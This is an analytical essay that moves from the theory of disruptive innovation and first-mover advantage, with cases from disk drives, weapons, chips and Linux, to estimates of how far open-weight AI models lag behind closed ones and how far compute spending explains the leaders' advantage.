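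The established firms knew how to build small drives. When makers of 14-inch drives introduced 8-inch models, these performed as well as the newcomers'. But two-thirds of the 14-inch firms never introduced one, the rest were about two years late, and all of them eventually left the industry. Christensen argues that they failed because they listened to their best customers. In early 1985 engineers at Seagate, by then an established firm itself, showed customers a working 3.5-inch drive. It held 20 megabytes, but the customers wanted 40 or 60, and Seagate's executives cancelled the project. Conner Peripherals, a new company, started shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1987 and took in $113 million in its first year.

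The established firms also had a financial reason to wait. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, estimated that they could innovate more cheaply than newcomers, but that new drives would have taken sales from their old ones. These lost sales explain at least 57% of the difference in innovation between established firms and newcomers.

Established firms in the disk-drive industry still led whenever their existing customers simply wanted a better drive. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, a finer version of the part that reads and writes data. Of the some sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to use thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. Heavy spending protected the leaders as long as everyone competed on capacity and speed, but not when newcomers sold drives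 that were worse on both to different customers.

### How often the theory fits

Christensen and Michael Raynor described 77 examples of disruption in two books. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh put these examples to about 80 industry experts and published the results in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*. They asked whether each case met four conditions:

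| Condition | Cases out of 77 |
|---|---|
| The established firms were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The products had come to exceed what customers needed | 17 |
| The established firms were able to respond | 47 |
| The established firms floundered (lost significant market share) | 48 |

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) met all four conditions. If the conditions were independent, about four or five cases would meet them all by chance (77 × 0.69 × 0.22 × 0.61 × 0.62 ≈ 4.4), so seven is weak support for a theory that links them. The test also favored the theory, because Christensen and Raynor had picked the examples themselves, and King and Baatartogtokh resolved disagreements between experts in the theory's favor.

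Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) objects that the study's reading of the theory is too literal. It argues that the 24 cases without steady improvement fall outside the theory and should not count against it, and that products exceeding customers' needs are a side issue. A co-author of the study replied there that, in Christensen's own account, excess performance creates the opening for a cheaper rival. Digitopoly's objection has some force, because requiring excess performance rules out 60 cases by itself. But dropping that requirement would not change the last row of the table. Even in examples chosen to show disruption, 38% of the established firms did not flounder.

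King and Baatartogtokh suggest other reasons why newcomers won. In at least 40% of the cases, changes in the market gave an advantage to whoever could operate on the largest scale. Refrigerated railway cars, for example, allowed a few huge meatpacking plants to undersell local butchers. Newcomers won some of these contests through large investments, not by being cheap to set up.

In at least 30% of the cases, there were many newcomers. Together they can threaten an established firm even if each one is more likely to fail than the firm is. Suppose the established firm has a 20% chance of finding a successful business model and each of 50 newcomers has a 2% chance. The chance that at least one newcomer succeeds is then about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

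The theory has a mixed record as a forecast too. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower warned the makers of 2.5-inch drives that 1.8-inch drives would displace them. The 2.5-inch drive survived, and manufacturers stopped making the 1.8-inch one.

*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) studied all 36 basic technologies that had competed in seven markets. Newcomers whose technology started out worse caused only 8% of the cases in which a new technology overtook the old one in performance, and 25% of the cases in which a firm selling the new technology overtook the largest firm selling the old one. Established firms were more likely than newcomers to cause a disruption, and technologies that started out worse were not usually cheaper. This is better evidence than Christensen's because nobody chose the technologies for their outcomes. It shows that a newcomer whose technology starts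 out worse sometimes overtakes a market leader, but that the more common threat is another established firm or a product that is better from the start.

### Does it pay to be first?

*First Movers Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three ways the first company to sell a new kind of product may keep its lead. It can stay ahead technically, because experience lowers its costs or because it wins the race for patents. It can take scarce resources before its rivals reach them. Or it can benefit from switching costs, the money and trouble customers would have to spend to change supplier. But the first company also faces much higher start-up costs than its followers and the risk that new technology will make its product obsolete, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*.

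Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, compared the success of pioneers, the first firms to sell each kind of product, with that of "early leaders", the firms with the largest market share once sales began to grow. They identified the pioneers from articles and books, many written while each market was young. The figures cover 36 kinds of product, from chewing gum to video recorders.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
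|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, and five years after them in markets that began after the Second World War. 3M sold a copying machine nine years before Xerox, and a small firm called MITS sold a personal computer six years before IBM.

Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to their willingness to spend heavily on developing the market. That is plausible, but the comparison is biased in their favor because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has succeeded, while a pioneer counts from its first sale. The study also did not measure how much each firm spent. It gives strong evidence that being first is not enough, but weaker evidence that money makes the difference.

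A firm that reaches the top can stay there for a long time. ARF's *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership* describes a study of 125 kinds of product between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product, and those that lost it almost never got it back.

### How famous cases mislead

Earlier research made pioneers look much safer than Golder and Tellis found them to be. It relied on surveys of surviving firms, which left out the pioneers that had failed. It also let firms classify themselves, and 52% of the firms in one large database said they were among the pioneers of their market. After a few decades, a successful company and its customers may believe that it came first even if it did not.

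In Golder and Tellis's samples, the share of pioneers that still led their markets varied with how the markets were chosen. Among seven markets with famous pioneers, two of the pioneers (29%) still led. Among 17 markets not picked for fame or stable leadership, only one did (6%). These samples are small, but a difference in this direction is expected because pioneers that lead a market for decades are more likely to become famous.

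Stories about cheap newcomers have the same problem. Between 1976 and 1995, 129 firms entered the disk-drive industry, and 109 of them failed. Business schools teach the story of Conner Peripherals but have forgotten most of the others. They also teach little about leaders that noticed a threat and dealt with it, because nothing dramatic followed. People can argue that money always wins by listing rich firms that survived, or argue the opposite by listing giants that fell, but neither list includes the failures needed to calculate a success rate.

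### Money and organisation in military competition

States face a similar choice when a rival adopts a new way of fighting. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) argues that adopting one requires both enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. He expects rich states to adopt innovations that are expensive but fit existing habits, and so keep their advantage. Smaller and newer forces may be the first to adopt innovations that are cheap but disrupt the organisation, while rich ones hesitate. He expects very few states to manage innovations that are both expensive and disruptive.

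Horowitz applies the theory to aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battle fleets and suicide terrorism. Carriers require money and organisational change. Britain's navy pioneered them during the First World War, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies were ahead of it in using them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group must change its methods and recruitment to adopt it, so under the theory flexible groups should do so sooner.

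But flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of a terrorist group, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing in H-Diplo/ISSF think size would be a better measure. The choice matters because a researcher who can pick the measure after seeing which groups changed can make almost any result fit the theory. The theory is more useful as a warning that a large budget does not by itself make an organisation change. The slow American adoption of small drones is another example of this.

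In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (winter 2018–19), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. They dispute the view, held by many scholars, that followers have an easier time than leaders because they can copy what took the leader years to discover. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had comparable ships in service by 1909. By contrast, China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the American F-22, and at first it used Russian engines.

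A complex machine is hard to copy because each part must be far more reliable than in a simple one, and the parts must also work together. Suppose a machine works only if every part works, and each part is 99.9% reliable. A machine with 100 parts will work 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), but one with 1,000 parts only 37%. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) says that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine. Much of the knowledge needed is also tacit, which means engineers acquire it through practice and never write it down. An article in War on the Rocks explains that spies who steal the drawings do not get this knowledge.

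China has made progress since 2019, and the J-20 now flies with Chinese engines. Gilli and Gilli's evidence is therefore better support for the claim that followers take a long time to catch up than for the claim that they never do. It also concerns machines that a follower must manufacture, so their argument is weaker when the follower can copy the finished product, as with software.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

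Jeffrey Ding challenges the "leading sectors" theory in his case for spreading technology widely, according to an IMF review (2024). Under that theory, the country that first masters a disruptive technology dominates the new industry and grows powerful from its profits. Ding focuses instead on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. These technologies affect the economy mostly through ordinary firms that learn to use them, which takes decades.

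The rise of the United States is one of the main cases in Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to a reviewer quoted by the book's publisher, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the key innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries usually credited with making the country the leading economy. Ding attributes the country's success largely to its wide base of trained engineers, who could apply new machinery across many industries. His counterexample is Japan, which led the world in consumer electronics and in important parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States economically.

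Ding's cases suggest that a country can gain more from a technology than the country that invented it. But his theory rests on a handful of industrial revolutions, in which countries also differed in many other ways, and a reviewer in Asia Policy (2025) found his answer "provocative albeit unsatisfying". The theory also doesn't predict that poor countries will win. Training engineers and re-equipping thousands of firms costs a lot, though the money goes to schools and ordinary businesses instead of a few leading laboratories.

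### Why capital ruled in chip-making and a free product ruled on servers

Making the most advanced computer chips is one of the clearest cases where heavy spending kept most rivals out. In the early 2000s more than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors of the day. By 2020 only three could: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. A new factory can cost more than $20 billion, and each machine that prints the finest patterns costs well over $100 million.

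High fixed costs favour the company with the most customers. Suppose a factory costs $4 billion a year to own. That is $40 per chip if it makes 100 million chips, but $400 per chip if it makes only 10 million. Higher production also gives engineers more chances to find and correct defects. A small producer lacks both advantages and still has to buy new equipment for the next generation of chips. GlobalFoundries, a large American manufacturer, stopped competing to make the most advanced chips in 2018 for this reason.

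Even in chipmaking, money was not enough to stay ahead. Intel had led the industry for decades and spent billions of dollars a year on its factories, but long delays with one generation of chips allowed TSMC to overtake it in the late 2010s. TSMC had started well behind the leaders in 1987, with backing from Taiwan's government. It made chips for companies that designed them but had no factories, which the big manufacturers had mostly neglected. That business helped it become one of the industry's biggest spenders.

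On servers, the computers that run websites and company systems, the free operating system Linux overtook versions of Unix sold by large companies. In the 1990s many companies ran their servers on Unix, which Sun, IBM and others sold with their own expensive hardware. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991 and soon allowed anyone to use and change it without charge. Linux now runs most of the internet's servers, and since 2017 it has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers.

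Several features of software made this possible. An extra copy of Linux costs almost nothing, so a small supplier has no disadvantage against a large one. Thousands of programmers can each improve a different part, and the licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to publish the changes. Linux also worked much like Unix, so companies could move their programs to it fairly easily and run them on cheap standard computers. But switching was harder on desktop computers, and only a few percent of them use Linux, largely because people depend on programs written for Windows.

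Linux was free to its users, but wealthy companies came to fund its development. IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year, and companies now pay most of the programmers who work on its core. IBM sold hardware and services, and a good free operating system made them more attractive. Companies whose profits depended on selling a rival system lost out.

Improving an open-weight AI model usually takes one large training run, so its makers cannot build it the way programmers built Linux, with thousands of volunteers each correcting a few lines of code.

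## How far behind the best AI models are the cheap ones?

Outside groups usually test new models within days of release, and their results show how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed models. For general ability, estimates of this lag made in 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months. Most of that spread comes from differences in methods and tests.

### Measuring a lag

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by picking a test score and comparing the dates when each kind of model first reached it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model, trained to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. It beat earlier models on several tests. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached some of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

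R1 did not match OpenAI's reasoning models on every test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported in 2025 that, after 11 months, open-weight models still scored below o1 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The lag on that test was therefore at least 11 months, and its full length could not be measured until an open-weight model matched o1's score.

Most published figures leave such scores out because they measure how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open-weight model. Estimating when open-weight models will reach today's frontier requires a forecast. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made both kinds of estimate in July for Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. K3 was about five months behind by the first measure, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined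 score from many benchmarks. For the forecast, trend lines suggested that Chinese models would take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners on 7 April.

The wait may be shorter than that forecast. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 by 4 November, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview. By that measure the wait was at most seven months, though a different index could show a longer one.

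The day of measurement matters too. Until a better open-weight model appears, the lag grows by a day each day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days at its release to 93 by 3 December. Estimates made on release day therefore catch open-weight models at their best. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro followed 100 days later. If no other open-weight model passed K3 in between, the average lag over that period was

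95 + (100 ÷ 2) = 145 days

which is nearly five months.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless its score was lower than the closed model's by a statistically significant margin. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after 14 months, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126.

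Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to score higher.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open-weight models trailed by 8 ECI points on average, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points take

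(8 ÷ 14) × 12 ≈ 7 months

The four-month estimate favors open-weight models where the results are statistically uncertain. The increase from the earlier estimate of three months is weak evidence that the gap has widened, because the earlier estimate's uncertainty range easily includes four months and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates.

People often confuse the lag of open-weight models with that of Chinese models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The open-weight lag is shorter partly because American companies made some of the best early open-weight models. By December 2026 the order had reversed, and Amazon Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

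Mozilla used METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates lasted, open-weight models would overtake closed ones on this measure. But these rates are fitted to a few recent models, so they are much less certain than the lag.

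The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a much longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
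| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 on ECI | 5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
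| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

### Public tests and private tests

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A statistical fit then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best explain all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3). If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

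DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind the best models, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro's closest match was GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro did much worse on the CAISI benchmarks whose questions developers cannot easily train on.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 96% |
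| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 81% |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | Private | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 79% |

Some of this contrast could arise because scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves little room for a gap on the easier tests. Comparing the odds of success instead of the scores corrects for that. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.5 and 2.7 times V4 Pro's on the two public tests, and about 4.5 times on each of the other two, so the limit explains only part of the contrast.

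The most likely remaining explanation is training towards the test. A developer can give its model thousands of practice problems that resemble a public benchmark, or the benchmark's questions and answers can end up in the training text by accident. Either way, the model's score rises more than its general ability. Closed developers can do this too, but those with many paying customers have other evidence of quality and less need to impress with benchmark scores. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any scores.

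A wider comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found the same pattern. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The private tests included more hard reasoning problems, which may explain some of the difference. Private tests can also favour closed models. For example, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has had access to many of the problems.

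Poor hosting may also make the lag look longer on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developer's own service and run the model through an outside company that promises not to store data. These companies sometimes set a model up badly, which lowers its score. The problem is common enough that Artificial Analysis launched an index in August 2026 to measure how much accuracy each host preserves. Poor hosting probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

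Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in November so that developers cannot train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

### Why estimates for Kimi K3 disagreed

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he argued that the model had overturned the usual view that China was six to eight months behind. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that the lag was at least four months, and more probably six.

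Test results supported both views. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, K3 was about a month and a half behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to work with software tools and short programming jobs, which K3 does well. ECI estimates how hard each benchmark is and also counts difficult mathematics, where K3 was weak. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved nearly 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. scaling01 calculated the preliminary five-month figure for ECI from the few results then available, but K3's weakness in mathematics is large enough that a broad index would almost certainly show a longer lag than Artificial Analysis did.

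Scores also don't reflect what it cost to get them. thezvi points out that K3's published scores all came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did in similar tests. A user who limits spending may see a wider gap than the scores show.

The price advantage shrinks further against a closed developer's own cheap model. CAISI looked for an American model about as good and as cheap as DeepSeek V4 Pro and found GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

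All these estimates cover released models only, so they leave out any extra lead that the top companies hold in private.

### Models that run on a single machine

The best open-weight models need a rack of expensive processors, so their lag behind the frontier doesn't apply to somebody with one computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

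Mozilla's figures for September 2026 are broadly consistent with that. The best open-weight model of any size was within three points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The best one that fits on a single server scored 52.6, about 10 points below the leader, and the best one that fits on a single data-centre processor scored 40, about 23 points below. Closed models had passed 40 by mid-February at the latest, so the single-processor model was at least six months behind. The lag for a home user is probably longer, since a gaming card can't hold as large a model as a data-centre processor.

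### Does the gap move in cycles?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue that the gap opens whenever a leading laboratory finds a new method and closes as others work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras and test each era's models on four benchmarks typical of the time. For each era, they measure how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model.

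| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

They conclude that the time open-weight models need to catch up roughly halves with each era. Three cases are very few for a trend, and the result depends on the choice of models. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests for the agent era, and an open-weight model took six months to match it. If GPT-5.2 replaces Opus 4.5 as the starting point, the time fell by less than a third. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B scored 86, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so an earlier open-weight model that they did not test may already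 have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Developers who closed a gap in this sense were still behind the leader. OpenAI had released o3, a much stronger reasoning model, six weeks before the updated R1 matched o1-preview.

Other evidence supports one full cycle in which open models caught up, fell behind and then began catching up again. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with the best closed model in the summer of 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened the gap that September, and DeepSeek-R1 narrowed it four months later.

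The trend since then is disputed. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, to 2.2 months with V4 Pro in April 2026. But in the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The choice of benchmarks explains part of the disagreement. yaroslavvb's 9.8-month peak comes from comparing V3 with Claude 3 Opus on tests designed for much later models. On the older tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, V3 came within two points of GPT-4o, which is newer than Claude 3 Opus.

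There is also a shorter cycle, driven by ordinary releases. It is easy to see in Artificial Analysis's scores for 2026, taken from yaroslavvb, Tom's Hardware and Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
| 17 June | Claude Fable 5: 60 | GLM-5.2: 51 | 9 |
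| 17 July | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 (weights released later that month) | 3 |
| Mid-September | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |

The gap tripled between July and September, although Kimi K3 did not change. Part of the jump in September came from harder questions, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests during these months. Claims that open-weight models have caught up or fallen behind again may reflect only which side released a model most recently.

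The short cycle is therefore well established, but the evidence for the longer one comes mainly from the arrival of reasoning models. Agents may be a second example. This is too little evidence to predict that open-weight models will match the next new method in two or three months.

### Has an open-weight model ever led?

No open-weight model has clearly led on a broad measure of ability. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, came close. Epoch AI estimated its score at 128 points, against 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference within the margin of error. The two stayed roughly level at the top until September. Raschka's index puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the best models when it was released.

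Kimi K3 appears to have outscored Fable 5 on the four agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues combined, though they still preferred Fable 5 for their own daily work. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* that the testing company Vals AI ranked K3 second overall, behind Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Open-weight models have led on particular tasks. In July 2026 K3 became the first Chinese model to take first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, in which people compare web pages built by two models and choose the better one. K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631. On the scale usually used for such ratings, this modest lead of 48 points means that people would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. K3 also came first, with 53%, on AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine office work across several business programs.

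More wins followed in the autumn. PYMNTS reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, and that Hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals.

Wins like these are easier to find with more benchmarks, because a model slightly worse overall will still come first on some. Moonshot AI published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks it chose itself. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12.

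## How much of the leaders' advantage comes from money?

Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, roughly eleven times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) combined. Both companies sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts, which few AI developers do. Epoch AI compared these accounts with press reports of Anthropic's finances. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

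| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |

The columns cover different lengths of time. At the same rates, a full year of compute would have cost MiniMax $240 million and Z.ai $384 million, so the ratio is

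6,800 ÷ (240 + 384) ≈ 11

For research and training alone, it is about seven.

The research gap has probably widened since. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026. In the same period, MiniMax (2026) spent $297 million on all its research and development, and Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan, or about $310 million, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Anthropic's spending on this compute alone was almost ten times the two companies' combined research and development spending. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that by the third quarter Anthropic was paying nearly $10 billion a quarter for compute of all kinds.

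MiniMax and Z.ai do not represent every cheaper rival. Alibaba is far richer than either, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have not published comparable accounts.

### What the money buys

Only a small part of a developer's research compute goes into the training runs that produce its released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, so about $4.5 billion went on experiments, training data written by models, and models it never released. Developers usually test an idea on small models before larger ones, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. A richer developer can try more ideas and afford more of the expensive tests on large models.

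Money also pays for inference. Models can often solve harder problems if they work for longer, but every extra token uses compute. Serving paying customers takes the same chips. Anthropic told investors that it doesn't have enough compute to meet demand for Claude, so even a very rich developer has to choose between research and sales.

The leading companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts typical pay for a junior research scientist at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

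Customers then help pay for the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, more than 600 times MiniMax's $20.8 million. Developers known for efficiency also want more capital. Fortune (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek was trying to raise $7.4 billion, about a hundred times its revenue for the first seven months of the year.

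The leaders are betting that their revenue will keep growing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the chips arrive, which is about one and a half times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. If sales stopped growing, the company would have trouble paying for the computing behind its lead.

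### The "secret sauce" study

The leaders might be ahead because they have more compute or because they know something their rivals don't. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They calculated each model's training compute as six operations per weight for each token of training text, and then fitted this equation:

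ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, with scores adjusted for lucky guesses. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term measures progress that all developers shared. The developer term, or "secret sauce", measures how much better a company's models do than their compute and date predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

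Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 converts it into compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last thirds of the data, and

10^(0.69 ÷ 0.79) ≈ 7.5

so a model from early 2023 needed 7.5 times as much compute to match one from late 2024.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain the rise in the best score from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also used it to explain the decrease in size of the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

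| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model above 15%: 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which by itself more than accounts for the improvement. Compute explained 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, or roughly 80 to 90%. Below the frontier, the improvement came from better technique. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

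Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explained 14%, and 47% was specific to individual models. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a test of hard mathematics, the gap was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had trained their models specifically for mathematics.

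The 88% is the share of GPT-4.5's own performance that the equation attributes to compute. It is not compute's share of the difference between two leading companies in the same month, whose budgets may be quite similar.

The frontier results also depend on an outsider's estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, because OpenAI has not published the figure. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute contributed 2.1 points instead of 2.9. The equation also assumes that every tenfold increase in compute helps equally, but among the larger models from major developers, a tenfold increase added only 0.47 points. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. Compute remains the largest factor under either correction, and it was also the largest when Mertens and colleagues left out every model whose compute was an outsider's estimate.

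It is harder to establish whether compute caused the improvement, because developers did not choose their budgets at random. A company is more likely to pay for a huge training run when its methods have already done well in smaller tests. It may also have better researchers and data. The regression would attribute some of the effect of better methods, researchers and data to compute.

The study also errs in the other direction, probably understating how much small, efficient models depend on money. It counts only the compute used to train the model itself, and leaves out experiments and any larger model that helped with the training. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down a much larger model it had already trained. Some of what looks like clever technique therefore took a lot of compute to develop.

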